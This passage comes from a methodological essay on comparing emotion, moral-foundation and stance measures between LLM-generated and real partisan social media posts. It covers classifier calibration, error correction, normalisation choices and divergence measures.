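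The lower figure may not be accurate, because Chalkidis wanted the neutral prompts to be even-handed, and prompts that encourage balance tend to produce it. Nobody checked the models' stance scores against human judgements. Still, a default prompt can clearly create a lean that researchers would attribute to the model.

In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) used 252 set-ups to simulate the answers of 85 real people to two psychological questionnaires. The set-ups combined nine models with different settings for randomness or reasoning effort, three amounts of detail about each person and three ways of presenting the questions. For each one, Cummins measured the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real scores, which is the least movement of scores needed to turn one distribution into the other.

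On the questionnaire about belief in a just world, random halves of the human data were about 0.05 apart. The simulated scores were on average 0.19 from the real ones, but the middle 95% of set-ups ranged from 0.04 to 0.36. With defensible settings, one researcher could therefore report a match as close as that between the two halves of the human data, while another could report a gap seven times as large. A set-up's accuracy on this questionnaire barely predicted its accuracy on the other.

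Picking the best set-up doesn't reliably solve the problem. Cummins used data from half of the 85 people to find the set-up that best reproduced the correlation between the two questionnaires. That set-up had an error of 0.003 on that half and 0.381 on the other. The same procedure worked much better on a second data set with 500 people, so the small sample was part of the problem.

Cummins warns against assuming that these results carry over to other kinds of simulation. But generating posts involves more choices than filling in a questionnaire, such as how long each post should be and what it should reply to, so its results are unlikely to be much more stable.

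### What to fix in advance and what to vary

Before generating any text, researchers should settle everything that defines the comparison, including how they assign partisanship, which topics they use, how much each topic counts, and the rules for dates, length and cleaning. Cummins also recommends choosing the measure of success and the human benchmark beforehand, ideally in a public preregistration. Researchers also need a rule for refusals. If a model refuses to write the angriest posts and researchers drop those requests, the remaining posts will be too calm. In Chalkidis's test, 5% of the answers to templated prompts were refusals, compared with 2% for model-written prompts. Because the refusal rate depends on the set-up, researchers should report it alongside the measured distance between human and model texts.

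A study should deliberately vary the choices that have no right answer. For the model text, these include the temperature, the wording of the prompts, whether the prompts come from templates, and how much they say about the imagined author. For the human text, the obvious one is the cut-off for partisanship. Rao, Guo and colleagues scored users' news links from 0 (left) to 1 (right) and counted users scoring up to 0.4 as liberals and those scoring 0.6 or more as conservatives. Repeating the comparison with 0.3 and 0.7 would show how much the partisan baseline depends on people near the middle.

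Researchers can then report the distance for every combination, in order of size, instead of a single number. Those who need a single best prompt should choose it using half of the human posts and measure the distance on the other half, keeping each author's posts in the same half. If a model's text is further from conservatives' posts than liberals' posts are, but only when the prompts come from templates, the templates are the most likely explanation.

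## From classifier output to label frequencies

A classifier gives each post a score for each label, and researchers have to turn these scores into one prevalence per label, such as how common anger is across the collection. Their method can create a false gap between human-written and model-written posts or hide a real one.

### Independent scores and competing scores

For each label, a classifier computes a raw score z, which can be any positive or negative number. Emotion classifiers such as SpanEmo apply a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^−z), to each score separately, so each output depends only on that label's score. Stance classifiers usually apply a softmax instead, which divides e^z for each label by the sum of e^z over all labels. The outputs therefore sum to one, and one label's output can rise only if another's falls.

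The table shows the results of both functions for two posts. The invented gas-tax post has raw scores of 2.2, 1.4, −1.4 and −3, and a post that only lists bus times has a raw score of −3 for every emotion.

| | Anger | Disgust | Fear | Optimism | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas-tax post, sigmoid | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.95 |
| Gas-tax post, softmax | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
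| Bus times, sigmoid | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Bus times, softmax | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the sigmoid scores correctly label the gas-tax post with both anger and disgust, while the softmax scores label it only with anger. The softmax scores also sum to 1 across the emotions for the post about bus times, even though it expresses none. Adding a "none" label would fix this, but a higher score for anger would still lower the score for disgust. Softmax suits stance, where the labels are mutually exclusive, but is a poor choice for emotions and moral foundations.

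### What to average

Researchers can count the posts that score above a cut-off, average the scores of all posts, or average only the scores of posts that carry the label. Suppose that a classifier gives angry posts an average score of 0.85 and other posts 0.08, and that a cut-off of 0.5 separates them perfectly. In the running example, half of the conservatives' posts and a quarter of the model's are angry:

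| Anger | Real conservatives | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of posts above the cut-off | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Average score of all posts | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Average score of angry posts only | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The last row measures the classifier's confidence when it detects anger, regardless of how often it does. If that confidence were 0.85 for all four emotions in both corpora, every distance between the corpora would be zero. A gap could appear only if one corpus expressed its emotions more blatantly than the other.

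He and colleagues describe an average of this last kind, but the large differences in anger in their charts suggest that they averaged over all tweets.

Averaging all the scores works if the classifier is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 30% of the posts with a score of 0.3 really carry the label. The classifier in the example is not quite calibrated, and averaging its scores shrinks the gap in anger from 25 points to 19.

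### Where to put the cut-off

Counting posts above a cut-off is simpler, but the result depends heavily on the cut-off. Yeste and Rosso (2026) measured this dependence in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*. They used news articles and party manifestos in which experts had labelled each sentence with none, one or several of 19 human values, such as security or achievement. Their main classifier averages three versions of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. They compared its counts with the experts' on 14,569 held-out sentences.

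| Method | Total count compared with the experts' |
|---|---|
| Cut-off of 0.5 | 39% too low |
| Cut-off that maximises F1 | 28% too high |
| Separate cut-offs that match the experts' frequencies on other labelled texts | Within 1% |
| Average of raw scores | 14% too high |
| Average of recalibrated scores | Exact |

Most researchers pick the cut-off with the best F1, because benchmarks rank classifiers by F1. F1 ignores texts that the classifier correctly leaves unlabelled, so labelling generously improves F1 when the label is rare. On Yeste and Rosso's data, the cut-off with the best F1 was between 0.23 and 0.29, and only about a fifth of the sentences with scores in that range carried the value. The cut-offs that matched the experts' frequencies had almost the same F1 but gave much more accurate counts. When these cut-offs were set on just 50 labelled documents, the total was typically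 off by no more than 4.4%.

The accuracy of these totals depended on the new texts resembling the labelled ones. When Yeste and Rosso split the corpus by each text's original language, the matched cut-offs missed a language's total by 16.5% on average and by up to 45%. Cut-offs tuned to give accurate totals for human tweets could therefore be far off for model-written ones.

### Language models as labellers

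Ma and colleagues found a reason to be cautious about using language models as labellers, which He and colleagues suggested for future studies. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and at each step a softmax divides the probability among all possible next tokens. When Llama 3 listed the emotions in a tweet, it put nearly all the probability on one label, wrote that label, and then did the same for the next.

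The probabilities at any one step are therefore weak evidence about the other labels. In the tweets, the second most probable label at the first step was not the next label generated in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the version of Llama, and when it was not generated next, it usually never appeared. Each prompt included ten worked examples, and Llama gave several labels more often when more of these examples had several. So the sum of the prevalences, which should depend only on the corpus, also depends partly on which examples the researchers chose.

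Ma and colleagues then tested several ways of scoring each label by comparing the scores with the fraction of human annotators who had chosen that label. They used two collections of Reddit comments, one that Trager and colleagues had labelled for moral foundations and GoEmotions, with its 27 emotions merged into seven. The distance below is the sum of the absolute differences between score and fraction over all labels, averaged over comments.

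| Method | Distance, moral foundations | Distance, emotions | F1, moral foundations | F1, emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, scores at the first step | 1.85 | 4.71 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 70B, labels it listed | 1.07 | 1.31 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3 70B, asked about each label separately | 1.27 | 1.32 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3 70B, highest score at any step | 0.92 | 1.27 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
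| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned on labelled comments | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on labelled comments | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

Asking Llama about each label separately stops the labels from competing, but it didn't bring its answers closer to the annotators' than taking the labels from its list. Training on labelled comments helped far more, and the much smaller BERT beat Llama even when both were trained this way.

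Newer models have the same trouble with emotions. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, had four language models label 2,000 GoEmotions comments with any of 28 categories, 40 times per comment. For each comment, they measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's label distribution and the human annotators' distribution. This is the square of the distance He and colleagues used, and it also runs from 0 to 1. The average was 0.45 for Qwen3-8B, 0.56 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.58 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.59 for Claude Haiku 4.5. RoBERTa, a small classifier trained on comments from the same collection, scored 0.30.

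These figures look worse than they would for a corpus. Each comment had only three to five annotators, so even a perfect labeller would differ from them by chance, and errors on individual comments can cancel in a total. The errors that don't cancel matter more here:

| Model's rate minus annotators' rate, in points | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
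| Disapproval | +18 | +16 | +27 | +2 |
| Amusement | +10 | +15 | +9 | +2 |
| Anger | +7 | +4 | +13 | +2 |
| Disgust | +3 | +3 | +13 | 0 |
| Optimism | −1 | −2 | −2 | −3 |
| Neutral | −12 | −4 | −14 | +16 |

Three of the four models labelled far too many comments as disapproval. Qwen3-8B had the best score mainly because it defaulted to neutral for many comments. All four were good at detecting gratitude and love, which people usually express with obvious words such as "thanks", but poor at detecting approval and realisation, which depend on context. Adjusting the scores to fit the human labels reduced the divergence by 12% to 14% for three models but increased it for Qwen3-8B.

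Language models may still work as labellers, since neither study tested a large current model and language models have done better on other tasks. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that Pinterest has used language models for over a year to estimate how much of what its users see breaks its rules, and that the models' decisions are about as good as human reviewers'. But Pinterest first tests each model and prompt against labels from its own experts.

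Asking the same model many times does not replace such a test. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had each of seven models judge ten times whether an answer matched a reference solution. On the half of their benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ten judgements carried as much information as one or two independent ones, because a model that misjudges a text tends to misjudge it every time.

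### How errors distort the frequencies

Two numbers describe a classifier's errors on a label. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the fraction of texts with the label that the classifier finds, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of texts without it that the classifier labels anyway. If the true prevalence is r, then:

observed prevalence = TPR × r + FPR × (1 − r)

Suppose that TPR is 0.8 and FPR is 0.1. A true prevalence of 0.50 then appears as 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.45, and a true 0.25 appears as 0.275. If every emotion in the running example had these error rates, the classifier would report:

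| | Anger | Disgust | Fear | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real conservatives, true | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Real conservatives, observed | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Real liberals, true | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Real liberals, observed | 0.415 | 0.31 | 0.275 | 0.24 |
| Model, true | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Model, observed | 0.275 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.415 |

The classifier's errors make common labels look rarer than they are and rare labels look more common. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the prevalence at which the error changes direction as FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR). Here that is one third, because the false positive rate (FPR) is 10% and the true positive rate (TPR) is 80%. False positives distort rare labels most. Of every 100 conservative posts, 10 are optimistic. The classifier labels 8 of those optimistic,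 but also 9 of the other 90, so more than half of the posts it labels optimistic are not. Dobi and colleagues therefore write their prompts to keep false positives down, even if the model misses some violations.

If the classifier's error rates are the same in every corpus, the measured gap between two corpora on any label is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR (Youden's J). Here J is 0.7, so the model's distance from conservatives in optimism falls from 35 points to 24.5, and the distance between real liberals and conservatives falls from 10 to 7. The model is still 3.5 times as far from conservatives as liberals are, because for any single label the errors don't change the ratio between the model's gap and the partisan baseline.

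### Whether one classifier's errors cancel

He and colleagues defend their imperfect classifiers on the grounds that the same ones label both sides of the comparison. This defence depends on equal error rates, but the same classifier can have different error rates on different texts.

Suppose that half of the human posts and half of the model's posts are angry. The FPR is 0.1 on both, but the classifier finds 70% of the angry human posts and 90% of the angry model posts, perhaps because the model expresses anger in plainer words. The observed prevalences are then:

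- human posts: 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.40
- model posts: 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.50

The classifier has produced a 10-point gap where none exists, as large as the real partisan gap in optimism. The partisan baseline can't reveal this error, because it compares human posts with human posts and so doesn't contain it. The same error rates could hide a real difference. If only 37.5% of the model's posts were angry, the classifier would label 40% of the posts in each corpus as angry.

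A classifier's error rates probably do differ between human and model-written text. In *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, Alsadhan (2026) trained emotion classifiers on human texts and tested them on texts by six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The classifiers did poorly, and so did classifiers trained on the models' texts and tested on human ones. The prompts may have contributed to this, since they told the models to convey an emotion without naming it or using a synonym, a restriction that people on social media don't have. So although the result shows that a classifier's error rates on human posts are a poor guide to its error rates on a model's, it can't show whether the classifier would find too much or too little anger in a model's political posts.

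A classifier's error rates can differ even between two kinds of human writing. One of the values Yeste and Rosso's classifier labels is concern for equality and justice. The classifier found 55% of the manifesto sentences that expressed this value, but only 41% of the news sentences that did. It also wrongly applied the label to 8.1% of the other manifesto sentences and 2.8% of the other news sentences.

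*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how bad the result can be. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions, and Mistral Large marked their answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the marks put it 12.7 points behind. Mistral's marks barely separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a J of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's answers. The same arithmetic applies to detecting anger, although the task is different.

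Very large gaps can still be evidence of a real difference despite this problem. In the running example, the classifier reports anger in 45% of conservative posts and 27.5% of the model's. If 50% of the posts in each group were actually angry, and the FPR were 0.1 for both, the classifier would have to find 80% of the angry human posts but only 45% of the model's. Researchers can do this calculation for any gap and judge whether the required difference in detection rates is believable. For a gap of 5 points, it usually will be.

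### Correcting the frequencies

If researchers know the error rates, they can work backwards from the observed prevalence to the true one. Solving the equation for r, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it for medical screening tests in 1978:

corrected prevalence = (observed prevalence − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

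With TPR 0.8 and FPR 0.1, an observed 0.45 becomes 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.50, as it should.

The correction has a price, because researchers have to estimate the error rates from hand-labelled texts. Let p be the observed prevalence in n texts, let r be the corrected prevalence, and suppose that the hand-labelled sample has m₁ texts with the label and m₀ without it. Lee and colleagues give the variance as approximately:

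[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + r² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²

Suppose a researcher has 2,000 generated tweets and 200 hand-labelled ones, half of them angry. With the figures above, the standard error is 3.9 points, so the 95% interval extends about 8 points either way. Generating a million tweets would reduce the standard error only to 3.6 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the hand-labelled sample. The difference between two corpora, each with its own sample of this size, would be uncertain by about 11 points either way, which is more than most partisan gaps in the example.

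The formula also shows which extra texts are most useful to label. For a label with a prevalence of 0.10, the most efficient sample has about seven texts without the label for each one with it, because false positives cause most of the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten texts of each kind, then using the results to decide what to label next.

If the observed prevalence is below the FPR, the corrected figure is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such figures to zero, which is reasonable but means that the method can't distinguish a rare label from an absent one. Dividing by TPR − FPR (J) also magnifies errors when the classifier is weak. At a J of 0.1, a one-point error in the observed prevalence becomes a ten-point error in the corrected figure.

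The worst mistake is to apply one pair of error rates to both corpora. In the example, the classifier finds 70% of angry human posts and 90% of angry model-written posts, so pooling the two gives a TPR of 0.8. The correction then turns the observed frequencies of 0.40 and 0.50 into 0.43 and 0.57, which widens the false gap from 10 points to 14. In Fiedler's biology test, a shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen instead of 12.7.

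Yeste and Rosso saw the same effect when they compared manifestos with news. Corrections of this type that used shared error rates made the differences between the genres 2.6 to 3.9 times too large. Uncorrected counts with matched cut-offs gave nearly the right differences, but only because two errors cancelled. The classifier's false positives rose in whichever genre expressed a value more often, which offset the usual shrinkage of the differences. Between languages the errors didn't cancel, and the differences in the counts were about 40% too small. Estimating the error rates separately for each group removed most of the bias but left so much noise that none of the nine real differences between manifestos and news was detectable.

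### Validating on both corpora

A simpler correction works better. Researchers label a random sample from each corpus by hand, run the classifier on the same sample, and subtract the classifier's prevalence from the hand-labeled one. They then add the difference to the classifier's figure for the whole corpus. For example, if the classifier finds anger in 40% of the corpus and 39% of the sample, but human labelers find it in 49% of the sample, the corrected figure is 50%. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It doesn't require equal error rates across corpora, and it avoids dividing by a small number.

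For a corpus of 2,000 posts, half of them angry, a classifier with a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.1, and 200 hand-labelled posts, the standard errors are approximately:

| Method | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| Hand-labelled sample alone | 3.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 4.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.3 |
| The same, with the classifier's contribution weighted to reduce noise | 2.9 |

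The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse here than using the hand labels alone. Even the best method does only modestly better than the hand labels, because this classifier isn't very good. When Yeste and Rosso combined prediction-powered inference with recalibrated scores, they detected 86% of the real differences between languages, compared with 49% for plain counts. They recommend at least 20 labelled documents per group, but 20 of their documents contain almost 600 sentences, so the recommendation doesn't justify labelling only 20 tweets.

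The method can still misjudge the size of a difference. In Fiedler's biology test, the weighted version correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8. When J is low, Fiedler advises researchers to weaken their claims rather than look for a cleverer correction.

A study comparing model and partisan posts should hand-label a sample from each group of real partisans and from the model's output under each prompt. At 200 posts per sample, the two human groups require 400 posts, which need labelling only once, and three prompts require another 600 for each model. Labelling this many posts for 36 models is impractical, but a study could do it for a few very different models and check whether the classifier's error rates are similar across them.

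The samples have to be random within each corpus, with topics in the same proportions as in the full comparison. A convenient set of clear examples would make the classifier look more accurate than it is. If a label is so rare that a random sample contains only a few cases, researchers can follow Dobi and colleagues, who sample likely cases more often and then weight each text by one divided by its chance of selection, so that the estimate still describes the whole corpus.

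The annotators should see the posts in mixed order, without knowing which ones a model wrote, because they may otherwise read anger in the model-written posts as less sincere. They should also follow the rule used to label the classifier's training data. SpanEmo was trained on tweets that were labeled with an emotion if at least two of seven people saw it, so annotators who require a majority would count many of its correct labels as false positives.

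With these samples, a study can report TPR, FPR and J for each label in each corpus, and the difference in J between human and model posts with its 95% interval. Fiedler treats an interval that excludes zero as a strong warning against shared error rates, but an interval that includes zero doesn't prove them safe. In a test on mathematics questions, the intervals included zero, yet correcting with shared error rates put one of two models 6 to 9 points behind the other when their accuracy was almost exactly equal.

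The intervals for the final prevalences should account for posts that are not independent. One user can write fifty of the angry tweets, so researchers should resample whole authors rather than single tweets. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* similarly resamples whole papers in its analysis of scientific reviews. It also redraws the classifier's error rates each time, so that the interval includes uncertainty about the classifier.

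## What normalising to one keeps and what it discards

After correcting the classifier's counts, researchers have one prevalence per label for each corpus. For emotions and moral foundations, they usually convert these prevalences into shares that sum to one before computing a distance, which changes what the distance measures.

### Three things to compare

Researchers can describe a corpus of multi-label posts by its prevalences, its label shares or its label sets.

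Prevalences treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question. In the running example, 50% of real conservatives' posts are angry and 50% are not, 40% show disgust and 60% do not, and so on. This gives four distributions, one per emotion, each with two outcomes. Label shares form a single distribution over labels, and label sets form one over posts.

| | Question it answers about anger | Real conservatives |
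|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | What fraction of posts are angry? | 0.50 |
| Label share | What fraction of all emotion labels are anger? | 0.42 |
| Label set | What fraction of posts are angry and nothing else? | Anything from 0 to 0.50 |

The last figure is a range because the prevalences don't show how often anger comes with another emotion.

A researcher needs prevalences to judge whether a model's posts would make a simulated forum as angry as a real one. Shares suit the narrower question of whether the model gets the balance between emotions right when it expresses any. Label sets suit questions about what individual posts are like.

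### A model that is half as emotional

Suppose that a model expresses every emotion exactly half as often as real conservatives do.

| | Anger | Disgust | Fear | Optimism | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real conservatives, prevalence | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| Half-as-emotional model, prevalence | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Either corpus, label share | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

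Because the shares are identical, the distance between them is zero under any formula, and the model would get a perfect score for matching conservatives. Real liberals would score worse, even though 45% of their posts are angry, which is far closer to the conservatives' 50% than the model's 25% is. A bland model could therefore easily pass the partisan baseline.

*MultiEmo-Bench* (Chen, Furusawa and colleagues, 2026), an image benchmark, shows a similar effect with real models. Twenty people looked at each of 10,344 images and chose all the emotions they felt from a list of eight. Each image received 22.9 votes on average, so the fractions of people choosing each emotion sum to about 1.15. Eleven models then scored each emotion from 0 to 100 in a separate request. Chen and colleagues divided the votes by 20 and the scores by 100, the highest possible values, and didn't make either set sum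 to one.

GPT-5-nano tended to give high scores to everything, and it predicted more than four emotions for 7,526 of the images. It scored about the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash on cosine similarity (0.725 and 0.727), which stays the same if all of a model's scores double. It did much worse on the Canberra distance (5.48 against 3.80, where lower is better), which adds up the relative error on each emotion. Its overscoring probably accounts for much of that difference, and a comparison of shares would not have shown it, just as cosine similarity did not.

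### How one label changes the others

Normalising also makes each label's share depend on how common the other labels are. If a model matches conservatives exactly on anger, disgust and fear but writes optimistic posts 50% of the time instead of 10%, its prevalences sum to 1.60 instead of 1.20, and anger's share falls from 0.42 to 0.31. A chart of the shares would correctly show too many optimistic posts, but it would also wrongly show too few angry ones, even though half of the model's posts are angry, the same proportion as for conservatives.

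He and colleagues reported much more optimism and much less anger and disgust in the models' tweets than in real ones. Some of the missing anger could be a by-product of the extra optimism if their charts show shares, but not if they show average scores. The difference affects what a developer should fix, because adding anger to a model that already has enough would make the match worse.

Models can also score one emotion lower because of another, even without normalisation. Chen and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.1 often gave an emotion a low score when it identified another as dominant, although each request asked about only one emotion. They could attribute this to the model because their scaling did not lower one score when another rose. If they had normalised the scores, this tendency would have been hard to distinguish from an effect of the scaling.

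### The case for shares

Shares have the advantage of cancelling errors that affect all labels in the same proportion. If a classifier finds 80% of the instances of each emotion in model-written posts and makes no false positives, all the prevalences are a fifth too low, but the shares are correct. Shares also correct for post length if longer posts contain proportionally more of every emotion.

Real classifiers rarely make errors of this kind. With the error rates from the previous section's example, anger's share among conservatives comes out as 0.36 instead of 0.42, because false positives inflate the rare emotions most. Normalising therefore doesn't replace checking the classifier on both corpora, and researchers who have checked it have less reason to normalise.

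### Pooling the labels or splitting each text

The two common ways to turn labels into shares can give quite different answers. Suppose one post is labelled with anger only and another with anger, disgust, sadness and fear.

| | Anger | Disgust | Sadness | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all labels | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Split each post's weight among its labels | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

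Suppose one post is labelled only with anger and a second with anger and three other emotions. Pooling counts all five labels, two of which are anger, so anger's share is 2/5 = 0.4. This is the same as dividing anger's prevalence by the sum of all the emotions' prevalences. Splitting gives each post a total weight of one, divided equally among its labels. Anger gets all of the first post's weight and a quarter of the second's, so its share is (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.625.

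Pooling gives the second post four times the influence of the first, so posts with many labels, which tend to be long, dominate the result. Splitting gives every post the same influence, but anger counts for less in a post that also expresses other emotions. A softmax classifier splits each post's weight automatically, because its scores for each post sum to one. Researchers who average such scores for the model's posts but pool yes-or-no labels for the human posts would find a difference even if the two sets of posts were identical.

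The choice can determine whether researchers find a gap. Suppose the two posts above are the human corpus and a model writes five posts with one emotion each: two angry, one disgusted, one sad and one fearful. If researchers pool the labels, the model's emotion shares match the human shares exactly. If they split each post's weight among its labels, the model's anger share is 0.40, against 0.625 for the humans. Neither comparison shows that every human post is angry while most of the model's are not.

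Pooling is usually the better default, because anyone can calculate pooled shares from a table of prevalences. Splitting requires the labels of each post, which many papers don't publish. Researchers should state which method they used, since shares from the two methods are not comparable.

### Posts without labels

Posts that carry no label do not affect pooled shares, so adding a thousand posts listing bus times to a corpus would leave every share unchanged. Splitting a post's weight among its labels is impossible when it has none, so researchers who use that method have to drop such posts or give them a category of their own.

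Adding "none" as an extra label is a poor way to restore what normalising loses, although it does catch a model that leaves too many posts without emotion. For example, two corpora of 100 posts might each have 50 posts that show no emotion. In the first, the other 50 posts all show both anger and disgust. In the second, 25 show only anger and 25 show only disgust.

| | Anger | Disgust | None |
|---|---|---|---|
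| First corpus, pooled | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Second corpus, pooled | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Either corpus, split by post | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Exactly half of the posts in each corpus are blank, but pooling makes the share of blank posts look larger in the second. Splitting gives the correct share but makes the corpora look identical, even though the first has twice as much anger and disgust.

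It is also unclear what "none" means. Chen and colleagues' annotators could choose "none of the above", so a "none" in their data is an annotator's judgement. For a classifier, it only means that no score passed the cut-off. The post may have no emotion, an emotion the classifier missed, or one that isn't on the list, such as gratitude, which the eleven-emotion scheme leaves out. The clearest solution is to report the fraction of unlabelled posts separately and leave "none" out of the pooled shares. In a comparison of label sets, "none" needs no special treatment because the empty set is one of the possible combinations.

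### Separating the mix from the total

Researchers can account for the total number of labels and still use a distance between distributions. A version of a standard measure works directly on prevalences and splits exactly into a part for the mix of labels and a part for their total.

The standard measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two sets of shares p and q, it is the sum over labels of p × log(p/q), which is zero only if the shares are identical. Let r and s be the prevalences of the same labels in two corpora, with totals R and S. The generalised divergence adds two terms for each label:

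D(r‖s) = sum over labels of [ r × log(r/s) − r + s ]

To split it, write each prevalence as its total multiplied by its share, so that r = Rp and s = Sq. Then:

1. The logarithm separates: log(r/s) = log(p/q) + log(R/S).
2. Multiplying by r = Rp and adding over labels gives R × KL(p‖q) + R × log(R/S), because the shares p sum to one.
3. The remaining terms, −r and +s, add up to −R + S.

The result is:

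D(r‖s) = R × KL(p‖q) + [ R × log(R/S) − R + S ]

The first part is zero if the shares match, and the part in brackets is zero if the totals match. Neither can be negative. Senetaire, Jeha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Energy-Based Models by Self-normalising the Likelihood*, derive this formula for training models whose probabilities are hard to normalise. *Divergences induced by dual subtractive and divisive normalizations of exponential families* (2023) gives the same formula and shows that the part in brackets is the generalised divergence between the two totals.

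With real conservatives as r and natural logarithms, the examples so far give:

| Compared with real conservatives | Mix | Total | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real liberals | 0.054 | 0 | 0.054 |
| Model steered to write as a conservative | 0.393 | 0.019 | 0.412 |
| Half-as-emotional model | 0 | 0.232 | 0.232 |
| Model with only optimism wrong (50%) | 0.184 | 0.055 | 0.239 |

The half-as-emotional model, which looked perfect on shares, is now more than four times as far from conservatives as liberals are. For the steered model, nearly all of the distance comes from the mix. Per 100 posts, it has 55 too few labels for anger, disgust and fear and 35 too many for optimism, and its total is close to the real one only because its errors offset each other. The part of the distance that comes from the total can therefore be small even when a model doesn't express each emotion about as often as people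 do.

The last row shows another advantage. Before the split into mix and total, D is a sum of one term per label, and each term is zero if that label's prevalences match. Here the terms for anger, disgust and fear are all zero and optimism accounts for the whole 0.239, so the false finding that the model isn't angry enough disappears.

Senetaire and colleagues also prove that if researchers multiply all of the model's prevalences by a single number before computing D, the number that minimises D is R/S. This makes the totals equal and leaves only the mix part. Comparing shares is therefore generous to the model, because it has the same effect as rescaling the model's prevalences by whatever factor gives the lowest D.

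The generalised divergence also has drawbacks. It isn't symmetric, so swapping the corpora changes the half-as-emotional model's distance from 0.232 to 0.184. It becomes infinite if the model never expresses an emotion that people do express, which can easily happen when a label is rare and the sample has only 2,000 posts. The total part depends on the classifier's cut-off, so a difference in totals may reflect the classifier more than the model. Researchers who don't trust their totals can report the two parts separately, so that readers can see how much of the distance comes from the totals.

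### Software that normalises without asking

Some researchers will have normalised their prevalences without knowing it. The standard Jensen-Shannon function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, rescales any inputs that don't sum to one. So does SciPy's entropy function, which computes the Kullback-Leibler divergence when given two lists. The rescaling is documented, but both functions do it automatically. The Kullback-Leibler function in the R package abdiv does the same.

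SciPy also has a function called kl_div, which leaves the inputs alone and computes the three terms r × log(r/s) − r + s for each label. Adding its results over the labels gives the generalised divergence. A fourth function, rel_entr, leaves out the last two terms. Comparing real conservatives with the half-as-emotional model gives a different picture depending on the function:

| SciPy function | Normalises its inputs | Conservatives first | Model first |
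|---|---|---|---|
| jensenshannon | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| entropy | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| kl_div, summed | No | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| rel_entr, summed | No | 0.83 | −0.42 |

The negative value in the last row shows that the ordinary formula doesn't work as a distance on numbers that don't sum to one. A quick way to test any unfamiliar function is to give it a list of prevalences and the same list doubled. If it returns zero, it ignores the total.

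The description by He and colleagues leaves out a normalising step, which a library function may have done silently. For emotions, they multiplied each distribution by a table of how closely related the emotions are, so even a distribution that summed to one beforehand would not do so afterwards. A corpus with nothing but anger, for example, would come out with a sum of about 5.4. The numbers had to be rescaled before the Jensen-Shannon distance could behave as the paper describes.

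Scaling by the maximum, as Chen and colleagues did, doesn't resolve this either. If their code passed the scaled numbers to a function like SciPy's jensenshannon, it normalised them anyway, and dividing by 20 or 100 had no effect on that measure. Their Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon results are also hard to interpret because they lack a human baseline. For the other six measures, they report how well people agree with each other, which they estimated by splitting each image's annotators into random halves and comparing the halves. They leave this baseline blank for the two divergences on the grounds that values aren't comparable when the reference distribution differs. That is a fair worry, but the reference differs for the other six measures too. Without a baseline, readers can't tell whether the models' Jensen-Shannon values, which range from 0.32 to 0.47, are good or bad.

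### When the combinations matter

Keeping the total doesn't recover the overlaps between labels. Here are two corpora of 100 posts, both with exactly the prevalences of the real conservatives in the running example:

| Label set | First corpus | Second corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Anger and disgust | 40 | 0 |
| Anger only | 10 | 50 |
| Disgust only | 0 | 20 |
| Disgust and fear | 0 | 20 |
| Fear only | 20 | 0 |
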